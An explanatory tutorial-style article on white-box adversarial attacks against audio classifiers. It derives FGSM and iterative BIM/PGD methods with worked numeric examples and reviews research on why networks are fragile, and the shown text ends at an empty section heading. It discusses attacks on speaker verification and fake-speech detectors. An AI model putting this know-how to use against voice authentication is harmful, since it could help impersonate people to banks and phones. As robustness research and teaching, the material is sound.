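# White-box adversarial attacks on audio classifiers: FGSM, iterative gradient methods and the Carlini-Wagner attack

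## What is a white-box attack on an audio classifier?

An audio classifier assigns a recording a label from a fixed list, such as dog bark, cello, a certain speaker or synthetic voice. Most current classifiers are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on their weights, often millions of numbers adjusted during training. An adversarial attack adds a signal, usually a very quiet one, to the recording to make the classifier mislabel it. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's weights and uses them to calculate this signal. We write x for the recording (the clip) and δ for the added signal (the perturbation), so the classifier receives x + δ.

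The idea comes from a December 2013 paper on image classifiers, *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues found that for every image they tried, on every network they studied, they could make a barely visible change that caused the network to mislabel it. They called the altered images adversarial examples. Random noise is much less effective. On handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1, calculated perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to 0%, while random noise with a standard deviation of 1 still left about half the digits correctly labelled.

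Kereliuk, Sturm and Larsen (2015), in *Deep Learning and Music Adversaries*, applied the method to music genre classifiers and found that the gap between random and calculated noise also exists in sound. Prinz and Flexer (2020), in *End-to-End Adversarial White Box Attacks on Music Instrument Classification*, attacked a small network with 12 labels, ten for instruments and two for singing. White noise about as loud as their quietest perturbations lowered accuracy only from 0.835 to 0.79. The calculated perturbations lowered it to between 0.25 and 0.02, depending on the attack and its settings, though some of them were far louder than the white noise.

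Researchers now attack classifiers of many kinds of sound, partly for security reasons. Subramanian, Benetos and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks in Sound Event Classification*, had in mind surveillance systems that must not label an explosion as harmless and self-driving cars that must not miss a horn. Voice systems are a more obvious target because banks and phones accept a voice as proof of identity. Kamel, Sood and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems*, reviewed 86 studies of attacks on such systems, including attacks on fake-speech detectors. They concluded that perturbations work well for an attacker with full access to the model but often fail when played through a loudspeaker.

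The other reason to attack a classifier is to find out what it has learned. Making a model mistake a gong for an accordion gains an attacker little, and Prinz and Flexer say that attacks on music software rarely pose a security threat. They are concerned with validity, and argue that if a change flips the label but leaves the instrument sounding the same, the label must depend on something other than the instrument. That inference seems a little quick, because a network could rely on real properties of a gong and still react far too strongly to tiny changes in them. Either way, a high test score has hidden a serious weakness. Prinz and Flexer also describe earlier work in which just filtering the audio, with no access to the model, disrupted classifiers of musical genre and emotion.

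Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give a further use that falls between these two. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure that occurs once in a billion inputs, so random testing cannot distinguish a system with that failure rate from one that never fails, but an attacker who searches for the failure may find it.

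### From sound to label

One second of sound sampled at 16 kHz consists of 16,000 measurements of air pressure. Speech Commands, a public collection of spoken words from Google, consists of one-second clips like this with 16 bits per sample, according to *End-to-end Keyword Spotting using Xception-1d* (2021). A 16-bit sample is a whole number from −32,768 to 32,767, so dividing each sample by 32,768 turns the clip into a list x of 16,000 numbers between −1 and 1.

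Few networks read the list directly. A fixed computation, the front end, first turns it into something closer to a picture, usually a log-mel spectrogram. *Multimodal Emergency Vehicle Classification via Audio-Visual Transformers and Knowledge Distillation* (2026) sets out the steps, and *AaSP* (2025), a paper on pretraining audio networks, has typical settings:

1. Cut the clip into overlapping windows of 400 samples (25 milliseconds), starting a new one every 160 samples (10 milliseconds), and fade each window out at its edges.
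2. Apply a Fourier transform to each window to get the energy at each frequency, here 513 frequencies from 0 to 8,000 Hz.
3. Pool these energies with 128 overlapping triangular filters. Their centres lie at equal distances on the mel scale, m = 2595 log₁₀(1 + f/700), which roughly follows human pitch perception. The lowest 1,000 Hz take up 1,000 mels and the remaining 7,000 Hz only about 1,840, so low frequencies get much finer treatment.
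4. Take the logarithm, after adding a small constant so that silence does not give minus infinity.

The front end turns one second of audio into a grid of 128 rows and about 100 columns. It has no weights to train, but it is still part of the model. *STFT Frontend Mismatch in Pretrained Audio Spectrogram Transformers* (2026) examines a widely used audio network that stores position information for one grid size, so if the window or hop changes, the shapes no longer match. An attacker who wants exact gradients therefore needs the front end's settings as well as the network's weights.

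The network then processes the grid. In *Evaluating CNN with Stacked Feature Representations and Audio Spectrogram Transformer Models* (2026), for instance, one of the networks cuts it into squares of 16 by 16 cells, turns each square into 768 numbers, passes these through a stack of transformer layers and ends with a linear layer that gives one score for each of 50 sound classes. These scores are the logits, written z. They can be any real numbers. A last function, softmax, turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

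pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The label is the class with the highest probability, which is also the class with the highest logit. Suppose a classifier with three classes gives a dog's bark the logits 4.0 for dog, 2.5 for car horn and 0.5 for siren. Softmax gives 0.80, 0.18 and 0.02, and the label is dog. The margin is the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit, which here is 4.0 − 2.5 = 1.5. An attack makes the label wrong when it pushes the margin below zero.

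Not every system fits this pattern exactly. Because many clips contain several sounds, some networks can assign several labels at once, with a separate yes-or-no output for each class. A speaker verification system, which checks whether a speaker is who they claim to be, usually turns the clip into a list of numbers describing the voice, compares it with a stored list for that person, and accepts if the similarity passes a threshold. The attack needs only a number to raise or lower, and both kinds of system compute one.

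### The loss and its two gradients

Training needs a measure of how wrong the network is on a clip whose correct label y is known. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class:

L(x, y) = −log p_y

With the natural logarithm, a probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. The bark above has a loss of 0.23. If a perturbation changed its logits to 2.8, 3.3 and 0.6, the probability of dog would fall to 0.36 and the loss would rise to 1.02. The margin would be −0.5, so the classifier would label the bark as a car horn.

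The loss depends on two sets of numbers, the weights θ and the clip, and a gradient exists for each. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, the notes of a university lecture, put the two side by side. Training holds the clips fixed and changes the weights to make the loss small:

minimise L(θ; x, y) over θ

An attack holds the weights fixed and changes the clip to make the loss large:

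maximise L(θ; x + δ, y) over small δ

Training and the attack both use back-propagation, which starts from the loss and works backwards through the layers with the chain rule. Training uses it to find the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. An attack continues the calculation past the first layer and back through the front end to the audio samples, which gives 16,000 slopes, one per sample. If the slope at sample 7,200 is 3, raising that sample by 0.001 raises the loss by about 0.003. If the slope is −3, lowering the sample by 0.001 has the same effect. This doesn't require special software. *Adversarial example using FGSM*, a tutorial for the common machine-learning library TensorFlow, does the same calculation on a ready-made image network.

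Someone without the weights could estimate the same slopes by changing one audio sample at a time and rerunning the classifier, but that takes 16,000 extra runs for one second of sound. Back-propagation computes all the slopes with one forward pass and one backward pass.

The attacker wants a wrong label, and the loss is only a proxy for that. With three classes, the correct one listed first, probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 give a loss of 0.92 and a correct label, while 0.48, 0.52 and 0 give a lower loss of 0.73 and a wrong label. An attack can therefore raise the loss without changing the label, so the choice of which quantity to optimize can affect whether it succeeds.

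### What the attacker knows and wants

Carlini and colleagues ask anyone who tests a defence to state a threat model, which is a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Without one, a claim that a classifier is robust cannot really be disproved, because the person making it can always say that it was not meant to cover the attack that succeeded.

A white-box attacker knows the classifier's architecture and weights and can compute gradients, while a black-box attacker can at most send clips and observe the outputs. Some attackers fall in between, such as one listed by Subramanian and colleagues who knows the architecture and the outputs but not the weights. FAKEBOB, a black-box attack on speaker verification, repeatedly sends altered clips to the system. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) allows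 it up to 150 rounds and also includes three white-box attacks that use gradients.

White-box attacks are worth studying even though a real target, such as a bank, is unlikely to publish its weights. Carlini and colleagues appeal to Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from nineteenth-century cryptography that designers should assume the enemy knows how the system works, because a design rarely stays secret. They add that robustness to white-box attacks implies robustness to black-box attacks, but not the reverse. This holds only if the white-box attack is a good one, and many published evaluations have used poor ones. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) attributes the popularity of the white-box setting partly to researchers publishing their models and defences, which anyone can then download and attack.

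An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong label. A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier outputs a label t that the attacker chose beforehand, so it lowers the loss for t instead of raising the loss for y. An untargeted attack is enough to get a gunshot past a detector, but getting into someone's bank account requires being accepted as that person, which is why every attack in the 2026 speaker verification paper is targeted. *Mirage Fools the Ear, Mute Hides the Truth* (2025), which covers systems that report which sounds occur and when, uses a stricter kind of target, where the attack must change the output over a three-second stretch and leave the rest of the timeline as it was.

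Results depend a good deal on how the attack's goal is defined. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, report targeted attacks with three choices of target: a random wrong label, the easiest wrong label to reach, and the hardest. Results also depend on how a paper treats clips that the classifier already gets wrong. An untargeted attack on such a clip succeeds with no perturbation, and Carlini and colleagues note that papers differ on whether to count it. Accuracy under attack, the share of clips still labelled correctly, avoids this problem. Success rate, the share of attacked clips on which the attack reaches its goal, is ambiguous unless the paper specifies which clips were attacked.

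### How large a change

Capabilities come down mostly to size, since an attacker with no limit could replace the bark with a recording of a horn. Audio papers mainly use two measures of size, both borrowed from work on images. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single sample:

‖δ‖∞ = maxᵢ |δᵢ|

The L2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length:

‖δ‖₂ = √(Σᵢ δᵢ²)

The L-infinity and L2 norms of a perturbation can differ sharply. If one sample in a clip of 16,000 changes by 0.1, both norms are 0.1 and the listener hears a click. If every sample changes by 0.001, up or down, the L-infinity norm is a hundred times smaller, but the L2 norm is about 0.126, slightly larger than before. The L2 norm also grows with the length of the clip, so an L2 limit means little unless the duration is known.

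With a norm chosen, the attacker's problem takes one of two forms. In the first, the limit is fixed and the attacker does as much damage as possible within it:

maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here ε (epsilon) is the largest change allowed to any one sample. In the second, the wrong label is fixed as a requirement and the attacker looks for the smallest perturbation that produces it:

minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to label(x + δ) ≠ y

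A targeted attack requires label(x + δ) = t instead. In both targeted and untargeted attacks, x + δ must stay between −1 and 1 to be a valid recording. Szegedy and colleagues posed the targeted form, which the Carlini-Wagner attack addresses. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method, which, like its iterative successors, addresses the untargeted form.

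The first form gives the classifier's accuracy at a stated ε. The second gives the size of the smallest harmful perturbation for each clip, and the accuracy at any limit is the share of clips for which that size is larger than the limit. Every attack is an approximation, because the loss of a realistic network has too many local maxima and minima for anyone to solve either problem exactly. A successful attack proves that the classifier is at least that fragile, but a failed attack doesn't prove that it is robust, because a better attack might succeed.

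An ε of 0.001 means little to anyone who works with sound, so audio papers usually report the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which compares the power of the clip with the power of the perturbation, in decibels:

SNR = 10 log₁₀(Σ xᵢ² / Σ δᵢ²) = 20 log₁₀(RMS(x) / RMS(δ))

RMS is the root-mean-square level, the square root of the average squared sample. A higher SNR means a quieter perturbation relative to the clip. If the perturbation is +ε or −ε at every sample, its RMS level is ε. For a clip with an RMS level of 0.1, a perturbation of ±0.01 therefore gives an SNR of 20 log₁₀(0.1/0.01) = 20 dB, and one of ±0.001 gives 40 dB.

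| ε | In steps of a 16-bit file | SNR, clip at RMS 0.1 | SNR, clip at RMS 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 328 | 20 dB | 0 dB |
| 0.003 | 98 | 30 dB | 10 dB |
| 0.001 | 33 | 40 dB | 20 dB |
| 0.0001 | 3 | 60 dB | 40 dB |

The last column shows why an ε quoted alone can mislead. A perturbation that is hard to notice in a loud clip can be as loud as the clip itself when the clip is quiet. The table gives the loudest case, in which the perturbation uses the full ε at every sample. Other perturbations within the same limit have a higher SNR.

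One can also convert an SNR into a limit on the perturbation's size. Kereliuk and colleagues chose an SNR first, then limited the L2 norm of the perturbation to the L2 norm of the original divided by 10^(SNR/20). At 15 dB, the limit in most of their experiments, the perturbation could be up to about 18% as large as the original. They applied this limit to the spectrogram, not the waveform, so it is not directly comparable with an SNR measured on the waveform's samples.

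Different units also make perturbation limits hard to compare. The 2026 speaker verification paper sets its L-infinity limit at 30 and its L2 limit at 6,400, which are too large for samples scaled between −1 and 1. If the limits are in 16-bit steps, as seems likely, an ε of 30 is about 0.0009 on the scale used here, or roughly 41 dB below a clip with an RMS level of 0.1.

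## How does one gradient step change the decision?

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the gradient of the loss once, then moves every audio sample by the same amount, ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues published it together with an explanation of why neural networks are so easy to fool. The attack is still used, but later research has disputed the explanation.

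### Deriving the step

Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the clip, so a one-second clip has 16,000 slopes g₁, g₂ and so on. For a small enough perturbation, the loss changes almost as if it were a tilted plane:

L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ

The attacker wants to make the sum as large as possible while keeping every |δᵢ| at or below ε. Because the limit applies to each sample separately, the attacker can choose each δᵢ separately too. The best choice is +ε where the slope is positive and −ε where it is negative, and either way the sample adds ε|gᵢ| to the sum. For the whole clip this gives

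δ = ε sign(g)

predicted rise in the loss = ε Σᵢ |gᵢ| = ε‖g‖₁

where ‖g‖₁, the L1 norm of the gradient, is the sum of the slopes with their minus signs dropped.

Suppose three samples have slopes of 3, −3 and 0.5, and ε is 0.001. The changes are then +0.001, −0.001 and +0.001, and the predicted rise is 0.0065. The third sample changes as much as the others despite its shallower slope, because an L-infinity limit applies to each sample separately and changing one less doesn't allow a larger change to another. An L2 limit applies to all the changes together, so the attacker does best to change the samples with steeper slopes more. The best perturbation is then proportional to g, and the predicted rise is ε‖g‖₂. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) gives a rule that covers both cases.

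To keep the recording valid, the attacker cuts off any value outside the range from −1 to 1:

x′ = clip(x + ε sign(∇ₓL(x, y)), −1, 1)

Clipping affects only samples within ε of full scale. A sample at 0.9995 that should rise by 0.001 stops at 1, and the loss rises slightly less than predicted. For a targeted attack, the attacker puts the target label t in place of the correct one and steps downhill instead of uphill:

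x′ = clip(x − ε sign(∇ₓL(x, t)), −1, 1)

The loss is only a proxy for a wrong label, but a low enough or high enough loss settles whether the label is right. When the loss is below 0.69, the correct class has a probability above 0.5, so the label must be right. With K classes, a loss above log K puts that probability below 1/K, and the label must be wrong because some other class has a higher probability. Between those values, the label depends on how the other classes share the remaining probability. For the dog's bark, with a loss of 0.23 and three possible labels, the loss must rise by nearly 0.5 before the label can change, and a rise of 0.9 is always enough.

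FGSM also changes nearly every sample by the full ε, in silent passages as well as loud ones, so its perturbation is about as loud as the limit allows. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) mentions that an attacker can afterwards search for a smaller ε that still works, but this only shortens the step without improving its direction.

Goodfellow and colleagues limited the largest change to any one input because an image with 8 bits per pixel discards everything below 1/255 of its range, so a classifier should not react to changes smaller than that. In their best-known example, a perturbation the size of the smallest bit made GoogLeNet, an image network, label a panda as a gibbon. This reasoning does not apply well to sound, because an ε of 0.001 is already 33 steps of a 16-bit recording. An audio attacker who uses this kind of limit has to justify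 it by what people can hear rather than by the precision of the file.

### How small changes add up

Suppose a linear classifier chooses between two classes by multiplying each of a clip's 16,000 audio samples by a weight and adding up the results. The classifier labels the clip correctly as long as this total, called the margin, is positive. Every weight is either 0.05 or −0.05, and the clip has a margin of 0.5.

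The attacker lowers each sample that has a positive weight by ε = 0.001 and raises each one that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each change reduces the margin by 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00005, but 16,000 of them reduce it by 0.8, from 0.5 to −0.3, which flips the label. Any ε above 0.000625 would have been enough. A perturbation of that size is 44 dB below a clip with an RMS level of 0.1.

If the attacker instead chooses each sign at random, most of the changes cancel. Their typical total grows with the square root of the number of samples, a factor of about 126 here, and the margin moves by around 0.006. Random changes would have to reach ±0.079, only 2 dB quieter than the clip itself, before their typical effect matched the margin. Even then, they would flip the label only about one time in six.

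The gap between calculated and random changes widens with the length of the clip, as long as the weights stay the same size:

| Clip at 16 kHz | Inputs | Effect of calculated signs on the margin | Typical effect of random signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 1,600 | 0.08 | 0.002 |
| 1 second | 16,000 | 0.8 | 0.006 |
| 10 seconds | 160,000 | 8 | 0.02 |

Goodfellow and colleagues make the same argument in general terms. With n inputs and an average weight of size m, the score moves by εmn, which can be large even when ε is tiny if n is large enough. They conclude that even a simple linear model is vulnerable if it has enough inputs.

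Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the original score also grows with n. If a ten-second clip contains ten times as much evidence as a one-second clip, its margin is 5 instead of 0.5, and flipping the label takes the same ε as before. They tested this with a linear classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. At 28 × 28 pixels, perturbations with an L2 norm of 4.6 made it mislabel 99% of the test digits. At 200 × 200 pixels, the same error rate required an L2 norm of 31. Both are a root-mean-square change of about 0.16 per pixel, so 50 times as many pixels made the classifier no easier to fool.

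Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found a different flaw. Weights usually shrink as inputs are added, because standard initialization gives them a typical size proportional to 1/√n to keep signals at a steady level from layer to layer. The effect of a calculated perturbation then grows with √n instead of n. In the ten-second clip above, the weights would be about 0.016, and the margin would move by 2.5 instead of 8.

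They proved this for untrained networks with convolutional and fully connected layers and ReLUs, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. They then checked it on trained networks by copying pixels to enlarge small photographs from 32 to as many as 256 pixels per side. Accuracy on unattacked images stayed the same, but the L1 norm of the gradient grew with √n and the networks became easier to attack. The copied pixels contain no new information, so the extra vulnerability came from input size alone. Training on attacked images weakened the effect and eventually removed it.

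The two experiments disagree partly because the classifiers differ. A linear classifier with smooth weights benefits from the added pixels about as much as an attacker does, while a deep network apparently does not. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also found that averaging layers make the gradients smaller. Neither team tested sound, and the proofs do not cover a log-mel front end, so these results do not establish that a long recording is always easier to attack than a short one.

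### The original results on images

Goodfellow and colleagues reported their main results on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, using an ε of 0.25 on pixel values between 0 and 1. A softmax classifier (a single linear layer followed by softmax) mislabelled 99.9% of the attacked digits. A maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions, mislabelled 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong labels. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, a convolutional maxout network mislabelled 87.15% of the attacked images at an ε of 0.1.

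These results are from 2014 and use a large ε of 0.25, a quarter of the range from white to black. Goodfellow and colleagues defend this choice because MNIST pixels are essentially either ink or no ink, and people can still read the digits. They also trained a maxout network on digits with a random +ε or −ε added to each pixel. The network still mislabelled 86.2% of the digits attacked with FGSM, which makes sense if random changes mostly cancel out and so rarely produce difficult training examples.

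For logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, no other perturbation within the limit does more damage than FGSM's. The signs of the gradient are the same everywhere, so recomputing them along the way would not improve the attack. A logistic regression model that distinguished 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% without the attack and 99% with it, again at an ε of 0.25.

The direction of the step is exact, but the predicted rise in the loss is only approximate. In the worked example above, the formula predicts a rise of 0.30, but the loss rises by 0.38 because cross-entropy gets steeper as the margin falls. This error doesn't matter to the attack, since the label depends on the margin. In a deep network, the direction is also approximate, because the gradient's signs can change as the clip changes.

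### Are networks too linear?

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples arise because networks are too linear. Szegedy and colleagues had earlier guessed that the cause was extreme non-linearity, with adversarial inputs lying in tiny pockets that are too rare to meet by chance but scattered so densely that one lies close to every ordinary image. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that engineers choose components such as ReLUs, maxout units and LSTMs (recurrent layers that carry information from one time step to the next) because nearly linear functions are easier to train. Their main evidence was that FGSM's perturbation, which is designed for a linear model, also fools deep networks, so these networks presumably behave much like linear models.

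Tanay and Griffin replied that linearity is not enough to make a classifier fragile. They created two classes of image with random noise in the left half and a right half that was black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier trained on 5,000 images of each class learned to ignore the noise and use the whole right half. To change its label, an attacker has to turn the black half grey and then white, which a person would also call a change of class. The perturbations that fool linear classifiers on MNIST are also plainly visible and look roughly like an average 3 minus an average 7, whereas those that fool GoogLeNet look like faint noise. Tanay and Griffin attribute fragility instead to the boundary between classes, which can tilt until it runs very close to the data without reducing accuracy on ordinary images.

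Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) tested linearity directly in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and is exactly linear within each one. Sotoudeh and Thakur devised a way to compute every point where a straight line crosses from one region into another. They drew lines from test images to FGSM-altered versions that the network mislabelled, and compared them with lines in random directions.

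The lines to FGSM images crossed many linear regions, so the networks were not strictly linear around each image. These lines usually crossed more regions than the random lines did. In one comparison on normally trained networks, the median ratio of FGSM to random crossings was 1.36, and the middle half of the ratios lay between 0.99 and 1.76. A network could still be nearly linear if its slopes were almost the same in all these regions, so Sotoudeh and Thakur also compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the line. The average error was more than 250%. They concluded that their results falsified the basic assumption of the linear explanation.

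This is strong evidence against the idea that a deep network behaves like a linear classifier around each input. It is weaker evidence about whether the first gradient is useful to an attacker. Sotoudeh and Thakur chose lines on which FGSM had worked, so the step succeeded there despite the bends. Also, the final loss depends only on the slope along the line, and the gradient can change a lot in other directions without affecting that slope.

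Other evidence suggests that the first gradient is often a good guide when ε is small. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues attacked networks trained in several ways, with perturbations limited to 0.5% of the pixel range, and found that vulnerability followed the average size of the gradient almost exactly. Their limit was 50 times smaller than in the MNIST experiments, so the difference in scale may explain part of the disagreement. *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Additive Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2020) reproduces plots of the input space around randomly chosen photographs, in which the boundaries between classes look nearly straight.

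The linear explanation is harder to reconcile with robust networks. Sotoudeh and Thakur found that a path of the same length crossed up to five times fewer linear regions in networks trained to resist attacks than in ordinary networks, which makes the robust networks more linear. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) similarly states that less linear classifiers are no more robust. However, *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026), a paper on altering data to keep networks from learning properly from it, uses the drop in accuracy under FGSM to measure how linear a network is.

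These findings are consistent because linearity and steepness are separate properties. A linear network with gentle slopes is hard to attack because ε‖g‖₁ is small. FGSM works very well on a linear network with steep slopes because the first gradient remains accurate for the whole step. A network that bends sharply may resist FGSM and still be fragile, so a poor FGSM result is weak evidence of robustness.

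Mathematicians have since proved that one gradient step is enough for some networks, though not for networks used in practice. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021) covers small networks with random weights, and *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extends the result to deeper, fully connected networks. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proves it for convolutional networks with two classes, where the sign of a single output decides the label.

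A simplified version of the proof shows what such an attack needs. If the output is at most a, the gradient has length at least C, and the gradient changes by no more than C/3 within a distance of 2a/C, then following the gradient downhill for that distance lowers the output by at least (2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3. This is more than a, so the label flips. In a random convolutional network, all three conditions usually hold, and the distance is on the order of ‖x‖₂/√n. For one second of audio, that would be 1/126 of the clip's L2 norm, an SNR of 42 dB, up to a constant factor that the theorem doesn't specify. The theorem assumes random weights, a fixed number of layers and smooth activation functions, which exclude ordinary ReLUs. Its step also follows the gradient rather than the gradient's sign.

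There is no consensus on what causes this weakness. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) suspect that networks are fragile because of superposition, which means that they store more features than they have units, so the features interfere with one another. In small artificial models, they could change robustness by changing the amount of superposition, and could also change the amount of superposition by changing robustness.

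Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, study the set of images that a network confidently assigns to one class. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, this set has about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, compared with roughly 20 at most for real photographs of a class, so almost any image is close to the set for almost any class. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional sets were more robust. An attacker can use FGSM without knowing which of these accounts is right, but needs to know how far to trust the first gradient.

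### Where one step misses on audio

For sound, a linear approximation can be inaccurate because the front end squares amplitudes and takes logarithms. If one cell of a spectrogram has an amplitude of 0.001, and its feature is the natural logarithm of the amplitude squared, the slope at that point is 2,000. When the attacker lowers the amplitude by 0.0005, the tangent gives a fall of 1 in the feature, but the actual fall is 1.4. When the attacker lowers it by 0.003, the tangent gives a fall of 6, but the amplitude passes through zero to −0.002. Its square is then four times the original, so the feature rises by 1.4 and the cell becomes louder instead of quieter. This is most likely to happen in quiet parts of a recording, where even a small ε is large compared with the signal.

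Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, observed a similar failure in DeepSpeech, a speech-to-text network. They tried to make it transcribe a chosen phrase and compared two directions from the original recording, the FGSM direction and the direction of a perturbation they already knew to work. The loss fell faster at first along the FGSM direction, but soon levelled off well above the value needed to produce the phrase. Along the other direction, it eventually reached that value. They attributed this to the front end, which is closely related to a log-mel spectrogram, and to the many rounds of LSTM processing, although Goodfellow and colleagues had named LSTMs among the components that make networks too linear.

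Carlini and Wagner called this preliminary evidence that linearity does not hold for audio. Their task was much harder than fooling a classifier, because the network had to output a whole phrase exactly. FGSM worked when they only wanted to make the transcription wrong, although their slower attacks needed less distortion. An untargeted attack on a classifier is probably closer to this easier case, and a targeted attack with many possible labels is probably harder.

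A larger ε raises the predicted loss in proportion, but it also moves the clip further from the only point where the attacker has computed the gradient, so the prediction can become less accurate. A larger ε is therefore not always better for the attacker. FGSM is a weak attack on many audio classifiers.

The gradient at the original input can even point the wrong way. Wiyatno and colleagues describe image networks, trained on FGSM examples, in which the loss rises in one direction close to the image but reaches much higher values in another. Tramèr and colleagues avoided this by using part of ε for a random step and computing the gradient from there. This fooled those networks more often than plain FGSM, even though the gradient-based part of the perturbation was smaller. The more general fix is to take a small step, recompute the gradient at the new point, and repeat.

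## Why do many small steps work better than one?

An iterative attack recomputes the gradient after every short step, so each gradient needs to be accurate only over that step, whereas FGSM's single gradient must be accurate over the whole distance ε. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) introduced the simplest version, the basic iterative method (BIM). *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) established a closely related method, projected gradient descent (PGD), as the usual test of a classifier's robustness.

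### The loop

Both attacks update the perturbation δ in a loop:

1. Choose a starting point. BIM sets δ to zero. PGD draws each δᵢ at random between −ε and ε.
2. Run the classifier on x + δ and back-propagate to get the gradient g of the loss at that point.
3. Take a step of size α in the direction of the gradient's sign: δ ← δ + α sign(g).
4. Project δ back into the allowed region, by setting any δᵢ above ε to ε and any below −ε to −ε.
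5. Clip x + δ to the range from −1 to 1, so that it remains a valid recording.
6. Stop, or return to step 2.

Targeted versions change the loss and the sign of the step just as targeted FGSM does.

Projection means moving to the nearest allowed point. Under an L-infinity limit, this comes down to cutting off each sample separately, as in step 4. Under an L2 limit, the attacker shrinks the whole perturbation if it is too long, and usually steps along the gradient itself, scaled to length α:

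δ ← δ + α g/‖g‖₂

δ ← δ · min(1, ε/‖δ‖₂)

With ε = 1, a two-sample perturbation of (1.2, −0.5) is clipped to (1, −0.5) under the L-infinity limit. The original perturbation has an L2 norm of 1.3, so under the L2 limit it is scaled down to (0.92, −0.38). Clipping the perturbed samples to the audio range afterwards cannot break either limit, because it only moves them back towards their original values.

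In *Mel Frequency Spectral Domain Defenses against Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems* (2022), Mehlman, Sreeram and colleagues also ran PGD with a minimum SNR limiting the perturbation, which amounts to an L2 limit proportional to the clip's L2 norm.

The attacker also needs a stopping rule. Alfonso Sallo, Esmaeilpour and Cardinal (2020), in *Adversarially Training for Audio Classifiers*, distinguish BIM-a, which stops as soon as the label is wrong, from BIM-b, which runs for a fixed number of steps. BIM-a tends to give a quieter perturbation that is barely enough to change the label. BIM-b can push the clip further into the wrong class, but its final result is not always the most damaging, so a careful attacker saves the most damaging version found during the run.

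Papers use the names BIM and PGD inconsistently. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (2026) distinguishes the two by their starting points but notes that many people treat them as identical. *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (Joshi, Villalba and colleagues, 2021) instead uses "BIM" for the L-infinity version and "PGD" for the same method under any norm. Readers therefore can't tell from the name alone whether an attack had a random start.

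### An example with two numbers

Suppose a clip has only two samples, and the attacker adds a to one and b to the other. With ε = 1, both numbers must stay between −1 and 1. The classifier has two classes and a margin of

m = 1 − a − 0.2b + 1.5ab

The margin is 1 before the attack and must fall below zero for the attack to succeed. Its slope is −1 + 1.5b with respect to a and −0.2 + 1.5a with respect to b. With two classes, the loss rises whenever the margin falls, so the attack increases a or b if its slope is negative and decreases it if its slope is positive.

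At (0, 0) both slopes are negative, so FGSM goes to (1, 1). If the margin were linear, it would be −0.2 there and the attack would succeed. But the product term adds 1.5, so the margin is 1.3 and the classifier is more confident than before the attack.

BIM with a step size of 0.25 takes a different route:

| Step | (a, b) | Margin | Slope for a | Slope for b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 1 | −1 | −0.2 |
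| 1 | (0.25, 0.25) | 0.79 | −0.63 | 0.18 |
| 2 | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | −1 | 0.55 |
| 3 | (0.75, −0.25) | 0.02 | −1.38 | 0.93 |
| 4 | (1, −0.5) | −0.65 | −1.75 | 1.3 |

The slope for b changes sign after the first step, so the attack lowers b from then on. FGSM never computes the gradient after that first step. BIM-a stops at (1, −0.5). BIM-b continues for two more steps, with projection holding a at 1, and reaches (1, −1), where the margin is −1.3.

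If α equals ε, the attack fails however long it runs. The first step goes to (1, 1), where both slopes are positive, so the next step returns to (0, 0) and the cycle repeats. In this example, any α above 2/3 causes the same problem.

If α is very small, the attack needs many more steps. With α = 0.01, ten steps reach only (0.1, 0.1), where the margin is still 0.895, and the label doesn't change until step 68. By then the perturbation is (0.68, −0.40), with an L2 norm of 0.79, compared with 1.12 when α was 0.25. An attacker who takes enough small steps can therefore find a smaller perturbation.

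### Choosing the step size and the number of steps

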